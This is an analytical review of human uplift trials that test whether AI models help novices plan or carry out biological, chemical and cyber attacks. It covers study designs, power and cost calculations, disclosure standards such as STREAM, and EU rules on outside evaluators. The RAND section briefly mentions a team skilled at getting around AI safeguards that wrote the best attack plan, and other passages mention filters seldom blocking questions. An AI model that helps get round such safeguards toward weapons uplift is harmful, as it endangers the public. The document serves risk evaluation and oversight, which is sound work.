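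Even so, the exercise seems to have contributed to a real decision. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but found this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It added filters to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biological research, and set up a programme to give vetted researchers access to the blocked abilities.

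### Do companies still run human trials?

Anthropic still tests its models with human participants, but not before every release and not always with a comparison group. Anthropic says in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. The card lists such trials among its methods, but the results it describes come from expert probing, a repeat of the crop exercise with five biologists, and an attempt by Anthropic's own science fellows to design a dangerous agent. None of these had a group working without the model, so they can't measure uplift. Seven of nine participants in the crop exercise did say they could not have finished without the model. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside reviewer complained that Anthropic's evaluations had drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks."

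A company can reasonably skip a trial for a weaker model if it has good evidence about a stronger one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, bases its judgement of biological risk on a comparison with Mythos 5. But people had tested an earlier version of Mythos 5, and Anthropic had not directly compared that version with the final one. The human evidence was therefore two steps removed from the model customers received.

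OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to run far fewer human trials than Anthropic, or at least publish fewer. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compares seven companies and lists one trial at Anthropic and none at the others, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It presumably covers only recent models, since it leaves out OpenAI's 2024 study. A 2026 survey of human studies by Amazon researchers and outside consultants includes that study but nothing later from OpenAI, and nothing from Google DeepMind. The survey is incomplete, since it omits Anthropic's 2026 trials. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did support Active Site's trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

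The survey appears in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which reports on Amazon's trial, a much larger one than any of Anthropic's. Amazon recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training to write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had an unreleased model from the start, another had only the internet, and a third spent six hours planning without the model and then four hours revising with it. Each plan received at least four ratings from a pool of 67 experts, who did not know whether the model had helped.

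Amazon's team decided in advance what would count as a material gain. It had to be statistically significant after correction, equal at least 10% of the scale, and appear both in new plans and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. It retested the model, found that the gain no longer exceeded the threshold, and only then released the model more widely.

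The rule is strict, because a model that greatly improved new plans but not existing ones would not count as dangerous, even though the difference would hardly matter to someone starting from nothing. Like OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons, the rule reduces false alarms but misses some real dangers.

### Should companies test their own models?

Amazon could test a model before anyone else had it, change the model in response, and test it again, which is harder for an outsider to do. A company can also remove the safeguards so that participants don't waste time on refusals, but it can give outsiders the same access, as the companies did for Active Site. A company's real advantage is that it knows when a new model will be ready, so it can start recruiting participants months ahead.

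Companies already pay outsiders to do much of the work. Gryphon Scientific wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks, and Deloitte graded Anthropic's 2025 trial. But the companies still interpreted the results themselves, which is where their conflict of interest is most serious. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that on "a very literal reading" of its policy, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to expert teams seeking new weapons. It argued that this was not the danger the policy was meant to address, applied a narrower standard, and said it would probably revise the wording, which it had done by June. The narrower standard may well be better, but a company selling the model should not be the only one to decide that.

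In Anthropic's favour, it was open about the change, and it twice added safeguards when, by its own account, a model had not clearly crossed a threshold. This is fairly strong evidence that it does not simply use its trials to justify what it already wanted to do. But filters are much cheaper than cancelling a release, and neither case shows what Anthropic would do if a trial suggested that filters were not enough.

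All of this is hard to check because the published reports give so few details. Gupta and colleagues cite a finding from the developers of STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, that no company's report met all of the standard's criteria. Their own paper doesn't name the model tested either, and it describes the retest in a single sentence without saying how many people took part. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, and Anthropic says it shares its complete assessments with its outside testing partners. But companies could publish each participant's total score without revealing anything about how to make a weapon, and with eight or ten people in each group, the list would fit on a few lines.

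## A ten-person laboratory pilot and an online study

Researchers can cut the cost of a human uplift study by recruiting fewer people or by running it online instead of in a laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for its work on nuclear weapons, has published a trial with only five people in each group, even smaller than Anthropic's groups of eight to ten. The Los Alamos pilot was too small to detect anything but an enormous gain from AI. SecureBio ran an online study with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, and found a large gain.

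### Five people with ChatGPT, five without

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups of five. One group could use the internet, and the other could use the internet and o1, a ChatGPT model. The task was to get bacteria to produce a protein, which is routine and harmless. It took three days, and each day's work depended on the day before. Everyone could try twice, and an expert briefly helped anyone who got stuck.

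| Outcome | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tests confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The o1 group did better on every line, but this is very weak evidence. If o1 made no difference, the o1 group would include at least three of the four people who finished on their first try about 26% of the time. For each of the other two lines, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to o1 half the time. With groups of five, a difference is statistically significant only if at least four more people succeed in one group than in the other. The experts' help also makes the comparison less clear, because it gave the internet group some of what the model was supposed to provide.

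Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more from watching people work. While preparing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The volunteers also found it distracting and mostly went back to text. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the red-button problem, but o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

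This is why they call the work descriptive. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation for uplift studies to aim for statistical power, and that researchers should instead record the kinds of mistakes people make at each stage. They also suggest letting participants attempt every stage, even after failing the one before. That would have helped Active Site, whose novices had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus.

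But the argument against statistical power is overstated, because differences between people are the reason to use large groups and assign participants at random. Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from these studies, but Anthropic had to decide which safeguards to put on Claude Opus 4 and used a numerical threshold to do so.

If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest giving the model to about 100 people to catch help that works about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, the chance of seeing even one such success is 63%, and a single success could just as well be luck.

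They are probably right about how long these studies take. Even for a study of this kind, designing the task, getting ethical approval, running the sessions and interpreting the results can take weeks to months. They conclude that nobody can do this for every new release. A single baseline study wouldn't be enough either, because models change quickly and even a new interface could alter the result. They propose running a few large studies, perhaps through a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps people, and then building automated tests of those areas for later models.

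### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the online study, gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets, most of them existing benchmarks. Ten of the novices came from non-technical backgrounds such as English, psychology and film. Together they worked through about 200 questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without it. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

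AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of successes per failure. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. Scores rose more on questions about working with human pathogens, from 10% to 41%.

The design is efficient because each of the ten non-technical participants served as their own comparison and answered many questions, whereas each of Active Site's participants counted once towards its main result. But most of the question sets provide evidence about only ten people.

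Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had attempted. On virology troubleshooting, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The exception was general molecular biology, where the experts scored 33% and the novices 25%. The experts had the internet but no AI, and they spent only 15 to 30 minutes on each question, while the novices could take up to an hour and a half. So the comparison shows that a novice with AI can match an expert who has no AI and spends less time on a written question, which is still remarkable.

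The models often did better without the novices. On the molecular biology questions, the best model working alone scored 49%, nearly twice the score of the novices using AI. The novices probably asked poor questions or overruled good answers.

The study's most alarming figure is that 89.6% of participants with AI had no difficulty with safety filters. This figure comes from an AI model that searched the participants' notes for complaints about refusals, and anyone who didn't complain counted as having had no difficulty. Many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory problems that there is little reason to block. When Zhang and colleagues gave the longest task directly to four models, two refused most or all of it. The figure is good evidence that filters seldom interfered with these questions, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if someone openly asked for help making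 a weapon.

That longest task, a virology design problem lasting up to 13 hours, was also the only one where AI didn't help. People with AI scored 53% and people without it 58%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper that the task was based on, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's benefit to novices on the other tasks came from helping them find the right information. But this task had only about 15 participants, and part of their instructions was missing by mistake.

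### RAND's 2024 planning exercise

Earlier studies of written tasks had found much less. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 15 teams of three researchers to play attackers and write a plan. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on it over seven weeks. The main comparison used 12 of the teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two models from summer 2023.

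Specialists in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9. Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.64). No plan scored in the range the scale defined as satisfactory. One of the models refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the web, so the exercise partly measured the model's safeguards.

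Two of the three extra teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and despite having a model they produced the worst and third-worst plans. The third team, made up of people skilled at getting around AI safeguards, produced the best. Its score is inflated, though, because it skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues found that this team owed its success mostly to careful reading of scientific papers, and concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI.

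With so few teams, the exercise could not have detected a modest gain. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it should guide later research and not count as conclusive. The exercise was also fairly labor-intensive, allowing for up to 3,600 hours of researchers' time to produce 15 plans.

### Why AI helped more on paper

Active Site's laboratory trial found no gain on its main measure, although its participants used models of the same generation as those in the online study. This may be partly because so few of its novices finished, but low statistical power can't easily explain the whole gap between the studies. AI multiplied accuracy by about 3.4 in the online study, while the upper end of the 95% range for Active Site's ratio was 2.62. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing estimates from such different studies, and the exact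 size of the gap means little. Still, the novices in the laboratory very probably benefited less from AI than those in the online study.

Newer models can't explain this difference, since the models Active Site used were at least as recent. Better models do help explain why the online study found so much more than RAND did with models from 2023, and they may also narrow the gap in future. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The second finding doesn't by itself show that the novices succeeded because of AI, since five of Active Site's novices completed the core tasks without it.

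The obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory.

Yet the details of Active Site's trial don't fit this explanation very well. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on technique. It didn't help with assembling DNA, where Rodriguez and colleagues showed that bad advice had often ruined the plan beforehand. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to get them right.

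A cybersecurity trial supports the same conclusion. For RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people with limited skills attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI produced no significant gain, and that participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with its help. So people can fail to benefit from AI even on a purely digital task that needs no manual skill, if it is long and difficult enough.

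Scoring explains more of the difference, because Active Site's main measure required success at three tasks in a row, while the online study counted each question separately. I think it matters more that an expert had already identified the problem in the written questions, described it in the right technical terms and, in most of the sets, listed the possible answers. A novice could paste all this into a chatbot, and about 80% of participants with AI asked for the answer directly at some point. In a laboratory, a beginner with a dish of dying cells has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask, and judge whether the reply makes sense.

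This would also explain why AI helped so little in RAND's exercise, and why Gupta and colleagues found a material gain for only one of four kinds of weapon when people wrote whole attack plans. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, however, Opus 4 seemed to help people a lot with written plans. The trial was tiny, but it is a reason not to treat the explanation as settled.

Differences between the participants probably matter less. Some people in the online study had tested AI models before, while Active Site's participants had only a four-hour course. But AI helped both the non-technical group and the programmers in the online study, so the gain didn't depend on one unusual group. Hong and colleagues also found no clear sign that earlier experience with AI changed AI's effect on the cell-growing task, although their trial was too small to rule this out.

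### What the cheaper studies can replace

A ten-person pilot is a useful rehearsal because it can reveal confusing instructions or a task that is too easy. The Los Alamos task was too easy, since three of the five people without AI finished it within two attempts. But a pilot this small can't show how large the full trial should be. One success among five people is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 72%, and Active Site's experience shows how much a wrong guess about that rate can harm a trial. A difference of one or two people is also too little evidence to justify approving or delaying a model.

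An online study can replace a laboratory trial for the narrower purpose of finding out whether untrained people can get a model's knowledge when they already have a well-written question. Researchers can repeat it for new models. But if the models score higher alone than people using them, a benchmark may be enough. Paying participants is worthwhile when the aim is to study their mistakes. In the online study, participants with AI who said they were 100% sure of an answer were right only about 45% of the time. A benchmark can't measure this overconfidence, which could ruin a long project.

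Short planning trials are the easiest to over-interpret. The AI company Reflection gave novices five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some with its model Beam and others with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and included a significant outlier, and that the result was not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group working without AI. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

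## Budgeting and reporting a human-subject study

A developer that wants a clearer answer than Reflection got from its five-hour planning trial has to decide how many people to recruit and how long to pay them. Both depend on the smallest gain from AI that the trial needs to detect. Large gains are fairly cheap to detect, but detecting small ones can cost many millions of dollars.

### Where the money goes

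Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to Luca Righetti's essay for METR. Righetti compares the trial's cost with that of two biology benchmarks, an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions.

The comparison makes the trial look better than it is, because a developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model. Righetti answers that models now beat most benchmarks within months, after which a benchmark can no longer show that they are worse than experts. That is true, but a beaten benchmark can still show whether a new model is roughly as good as one that people have already used in a laboratory, at least until scores reach the ceiling. Righetti's own proposals rely on benchmarks for something like this.

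A trial's budget has three parts:

total cost = fixed costs + (participants × cost per participant) + (models × cost per model)

The fixed costs cover designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval, equipping a laboratory and paying the core staff. Each participant adds costs for wages, materials and judging the results. Righetti writes that most of the costs are fixed, but he doesn't break them down.

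In 2026, Active Site advertised pay of $26.25 an hour, which comes to about $4,100 for 156 hours, or between $4,300 and $6,500 with the bonus. If the 2025 participants earned the same, their pay alone was 35% to 52% of the $1.9 million, before materials. By this rough estimate, fixed costs may have been more than half of the total, but probably not much more.

In a written study, a major expense is experts' time rather than a laboratory. For Amazon's trial of attack plans, Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people. Over 2,000 registered, and the researchers checked every registration by hand, which left 527 usable participants. About a third of them submitted two plans, and each plan needed at least four ratings, so the experts had to produce roughly 2,800 ratings. The researchers describe this reliance on experts as a significant limit on cost and scale. They suggest that AI models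 could score the plans first, with experts checking the scores, provided someone tests the AI scores against purely human ones.

The cost of adding a model depends on whether the trial has to measure each model's effect separately. Active Site let participants in its AI group choose freely among models from three companies, so adding another model cost almost nothing, but the trial couldn't show which one helped. If each model needs its own group, each added model adds the cost of that group's wages and materials.

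### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80%, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect. When the outcome is success or failure, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

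Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% cutoff for significance and 0.84 from the 80% power. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the groups, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in Active Site's trial, and the developer wants to detect a gain of 5 percentage points, to 11.6%. The terms in square brackets add up to 0.0616 + 0.1025, or 0.1642. Dividing by 0.05² gives 65.7, and multiplying by 7.85 gives 516, the number of people needed in each group.

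The table repeats the calculation for other gains and gives two estimates of the cost. The first uses the 2025 trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, which is too high for a large trial because some costs, such as ethics approval, don't grow with each added participant. The second assumes fixed costs of $980,000 plus $6,000 per participant, which reproduces the 2025 trial's total of $1.9 million for 153 people.

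| Gain from AI | Success rate with AI | People per group | Cost at $12,400 a head | Cost with about half fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 21.6% | 81 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 10 points | 16.6% | 158 | $3.9 million | $2.9 million |
| 6.6 points (a doubling) | 13.2% | 318 | $7.9 million | $4.8 million |
| 5 points | 11.6% | 516 | $12.8 million | $7.2 million |

A trial the size of Active Site's, with about 76 people per group, can therefore reliably detect only gains of about 15 points or more. If the true effect is closer to the 1.42-fold gain that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task, a trial would need about 1,500 people per group to detect it reliably.

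The $7.2 million estimate is probably too low. Active Site fitted 153 people into its laboratory by running a morning and an afternoon shift. At that rate, 1,032 people would need seven rounds of eight weeks, which is more than a year of sessions. The organisers would have to pay staff for all that time or rent more laboratories, so some of the "fixed" costs would grow too. Developers would also release several new models before the last round ended. Detecting a 5-point gain would probably cost between $7 million and $13 million.

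Different statistical choices change these numbers, but detecting a small gain still requires a large study. Active Site used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI, and this lowers the requirement for a 5-point gain to about 405 people per group. The formula is less accurate when few people succeed, so Hong and colleagues switched to an exact test, which requires somewhat larger groups.

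*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a much stricter cutoff of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false alarms in a young field set bad precedents. That would raise the number of participants to about 875 per group. The stricter cutoff makes sense for a scientific claim that AI helps people, but less sense for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, because it would miss more real dangers.

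### Guessing the success rate in advance

The formula requires the success rate of people without AI, which nobody knows until the trial is over. In its plan, Active Site assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. With those rates, 90% power and a one-sided test, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 that the team calculated.

The team overestimated how many participants would succeed at the individual tasks. It assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would assemble the DNA and 42% would produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did. Because the main outcome required success at every core task, these errors compounded.

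The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected would have led to a better plan. The same calculation gives about 115 people per group with the median forecasts of 12% and 27%, and about 280 with the superforecasters' 8% and 16%. Asking 77 people for forecasts costs very little compared with running a trial that is too small, so it would be sensible to ask them before setting the number of participants.

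Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, but estimating a 6.6% success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 95 people, more than Active Site had in either group. Running the trial in rounds is cheaper. After the first round, the statistician can look at the overall success rate, without comparing the groups, and recalculate how many people the later rounds need. Clinical researchers sometimes do this. Future novice trials can also start from the 2025 result if they use similar tasks and people.

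### Getting more from fewer people

Human studies differ enormously in how much of people's time they use.

| Study | Task | Participants | Time each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | 153 | 156 hours | 23,900 hours |
| Gupta and colleagues | Attack plans | 527 | 6 or 10 hours | about 3,900 hours |
| Mouton and colleagues | Attack plans | 45 | up to 80 hours | up to 3,600 hours |
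| OpenAI, 2024 | Written tasks | 100 | up to 5 hours | up to 500 hours |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Laboratory instructions | 28 | 16 hours | about 450 hours |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Laboratory work | 10 | 3 to 6 days | up to 60 days |

The total number of participants can mislead readers about a study's statistical power. Amazon's trial had more than three times as many people as Active Site's, but it split them into three groups for each of four kinds of weapon, so each group had only 35 to 49 people. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study that split 110 people into two equal groups could reliably detect a rise from 6.6% only if the rise was about 19 percentage points or more.

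A study can get more information from each participant by scoring their work instead of recording only success or failure. Anthropic's 2025 trial graded plans as a percentage. If the 13-point margin it reported is the standard deviation, groups of eight could reliably detect a gap of about 20 points, roughly half the gap Anthropic found. With pass or fail grading, the same groups could reliably detect only gaps well over 60 points. Active Site's record of 22 separate steps similarly provided more information than its main outcome.

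However, a better score may not mean more danger, since a plan can improve from 25% to 63% and still fail because of one mistake. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) report that many of the practitioners they interviewed found planning an attack on paper "highly dubious" as a proxy for realistic threats. The cheapest way to gain statistical power may therefore produce a precise result that doesn't measure real danger.

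Another option is to change what the trial has to prove. Most trials test whether AI makes a significant difference. Small trials usually don't find one, which rewards developers for keeping their trials small. A standard could instead require the developer to show that any gain is below a stated limit, so a trial too small to show this would not pass. Clinical researchers use a similar design, called a non-inferiority trial, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

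If 6.6% of people succeed with or without AI, about 97 people per group would usually be enough to rule out a gain of 10 percentage points. Under the second set of cost assumptions, that would cost about $2.1 million. Ruling out a gain of 5 points would take about 390 people per group and cost about $5.6 million. If the model helps slightly, the trial would have to be larger. For example, ruling out a gain of 10 points when the true gain is 2 would take about 170 people per group. A harmless model could still fail by chance, but the developer could reduce that risk by paying for more participants.

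### Two trials a year

Righetti would run trials about twice a year at first and more often later, rather than one for every release. He would include several models in each trial and use the results to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model. He suggests that if decision-makers needed constant evidence, a trial could run continuously and recruit new participants as new models came out.

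Running two trials a year like the 2025 one would cost $3.8 million annually. Staff from six companies helped with that trial, and if those companies split the bill equally, each would pay about $630,000, a small amount for companies of that size. But trials this small can reliably detect only gains of about 15 percentage points or more. Righetti uses a 15-point gain as an example of a result that should affect policy, but trials could repeatedly miss a gain of 5 points. Researchers could combine the results, but at two trials a year it would take about three and a half years to accumulate 1,032 people, who would have used very different models.

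Testing several models together saves money if they share a comparison group. Three models need six groups if tested in separate trials but only four if tested together. At 76 people per group and $6,000 per person, sharing saves about $900,000 in participant costs alone. A shared group works best for comparing each model with the internet. Finding out which of two similar models helps more would take much larger groups, because the difference between them is probably small.

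The results would also arrive late. If a model were released just after one trial began, the next would start almost six months later and take two more months to finish. If publication then took six months, as it did in 2025, the public would see the result 14 months after the release. Companies would probably see it sooner, and Righetti thinks experienced teams can shorten the preparation. Active Site advertised for two eight-week rounds in 2026, so sessions twice a year seem feasible. It is less clear whether the same team can also analyse the results that quickly.

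Righetti accepts that the plan fails when a developer can't reverse a release, as when it publishes a model's weights. The developer would then need the evidence before release. It could delay the release or cite an existing trial of a model at least as capable. Citing a trial would often be cheaper, but it only works if benchmarks can show that the two models are comparable.

Righetti says the plan also fails when the possible harm between trials is intolerable or the next trial is too far away. Even when a release is reversible, the developer needs to have better safeguards ready. Recent filters for chemical and biological questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, according to Righetti. He therefore wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, and to decide in advance what result would make them switch the safeguards on. Otherwise, a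 company could discover a danger in a twice-yearly trial and then spend months trying to fix it.

### Staff and funding

Righetti argues that skilled staff, especially people who can run complicated operations, are scarcer than money. Staff have to test the tasks, supervise beginners in the laboratory and read hundreds of pages of chat records to find where a model gave bad advice. He has some interest in making this argument, since he helped run the trial and his essay advertises jobs at Active Site. Paskov and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the trial, found some evidence of a shortage. They contacted 53 people with relevant experience, and in later rounds interviewees often named researchers already on the list.

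Money is a bigger constraint when participants are professionals. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a study of AI in legal work had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Trials with experienced biologists would face the same problem. A lack of money can also cause staff shortages, because few people will specialise in running these trials if each one depends on a new grant. Steady funding for two trials a year might do more to create skilled teams than a much larger sum for a single trial.

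Righetti suggests that companies could pool money for the trials or government institutes could run them. Active Site already received some pooled funding through the Frontier Model Forum. Pooling makes sense because much of what a trial produces is useful to everyone. If one company pays to find out how many novices succeed with the internet alone, its competitors can use the result for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay.

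Paskov and colleagues similarly argue for public and philanthropic funding of studies that no single organisation has a reason to undertake. Their interviewees also proposed shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the cost of designing and piloting them. If Active Site's fixed costs were about $1 million, reusing its tasks could save later trials a substantial part of that. But a developer that knows the reused tasks could train its model on them.

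### What STREAM asks evaluators to disclose

STREAM is a standard for what AI companies should report about their tests for chemical and biological dangers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, including Righetti, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It grades how fully a company reports a test, not how good the test was. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria, and must satisfy all of them to count as giving outsiders enough information to scrutinise the test.

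Those 28 criteria apply to benchmarks. STREAM covers human studies only in an appendix of preliminary guidance, which carries no points, so a company could earn a perfect score while describing its human trial in a single sentence.

In the appendix, McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to say how they chose the task and whether they consulted experts in the subject. Evaluators should also describe how they recruited participants and what they meant by terms like "novice". They should report how much AI training participants had, which models they used, whether the safeguards were on, and how the evaluators tried to prevent cheating, and state what the study does and doesn't have the power to show.

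McCaslin and colleagues set no minimum number of participants. They acknowledge that a study with enough statistical power needs a large sample, which evaluators may not be able to afford. They write that small studies can still be valuable if evaluators don't overstate their findings.

A fixed minimum sample size would also be hard to choose. With 76 people per group, the smallest gain a trial can detect is about 15 percentage points when 6.6% succeed without AI, and about 21 points when 55% do, as in Active Site's cell-growing task. A study that scores plans needs fewer people than a trial in either case. If a standard required 500 people per group for every study, developers would have a strong reason to replace laboratory work with short written tasks or to stop running human trials.

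A company can disclose that its trial had little chance of finding anything and still release the model. But readers will then notice if the company presents that trial as evidence of safety. McCaslin and colleagues single out Anthropic's 2025 trial of weapon plans as the kind of test that could be very informative, but is less valuable if outsiders can't examine the method. Anthropic didn't say whether it assigned people at random or what its 13-point margin meant, though each would have taken only a sentence to explain.

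Security is a better reason to leave out details of the task itself. STREAM allows a company to give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the public report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with such institutes, so this shouldn't be a great burden.

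### Borrowing from clinical trials

McCaslin and colleagues direct evaluators to standards from medical research, where people have worked on similar problems for decades. SPIRIT lists what researchers should write down before a trial begins, and CONSORT lists what they should report afterwards. ICH E9 covers the statistics. Under its later addendum, researchers should define exactly what they are estimating, including how they will count people who drop out.

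Hong and colleagues followed CONSORT and the addendum, and the rule on dropouts affected what they could report. Twenty-five of their 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis kept these people in their assigned groups and counted them as not finishing. If Hong and colleagues had been free to exclude them after seeing the results, they could have reported a significant benefit for growing cells. Following the standard cost little compared with the laboratory, because it mostly required decisions and paperwork.

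Some rules for medical trials are hard to apply to AI studies. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a company can change an AI model without telling anyone. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while the researcher's team was preparing its study. Their interviewees want developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. Evaluators can't buy that guarantee unless the developer agrees.

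Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they try. One suggestion from the interviews is to end the study with an amnesty, when people can admit to secret AI use without losing pay. In Active Site's exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusion.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts the older standards into 33 guidelines for AI trials. It sets out four levels of openness, from lowest to highest: disclosure, sharing the data and code, having an independent party check them, and having others repeat the analysis or the study. The second and third levels each require the one before, so a company that keeps its data secret can't reach the third by having a government institute check it.

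The full set of guidelines would be demanding for a small team, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI trials. But a template requiring researchers to state who took part, what they compared, how large the effect was and how uncertain it is would be easy to adopt now. Active Site's result would read roughly as follows: among Boston-area adults with almost no laboratory experience, the share who completed three core tasks in eight weeks was 1.4 percentage points lower with access to mid-2025 models than with the internet alone, with a 95% range from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher.

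## The European Union's rules on outside evaluators

The STREAM standard is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is law, and since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine AI developers that break it. The Act requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models. A Code of Practice sets out how they can do this and when they need outside evaluators.

### What is binding and what is voluntary

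The Act's strictest rules for AI models cover those "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. By default this includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate such a model and then assess and reduce its risks. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

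Independent experts drafted the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act but can prove compliance in other ways. The detailed rules on outside evaluators are in the Code, so a company that hasn't signed could argue that tests by its own staff are enough.

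By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the evaluation rules. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

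### When a developer needs outside evaluators

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the full text. Before releasing a model, a signatory must assess several risks, including cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its own staff must test the model, and Appendix 3.5 also requires testing by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", who need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security.

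The first of two exemptions from outside evaluation is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must have passed a full assessment or gone on sale before the Code was published. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must have no other reason to expect new dangers. If the reference model scored 45% on a virology benchmark and the new model scored 43%, the developer could probably skip the outside evaluation, but not if the new model scored 60%.

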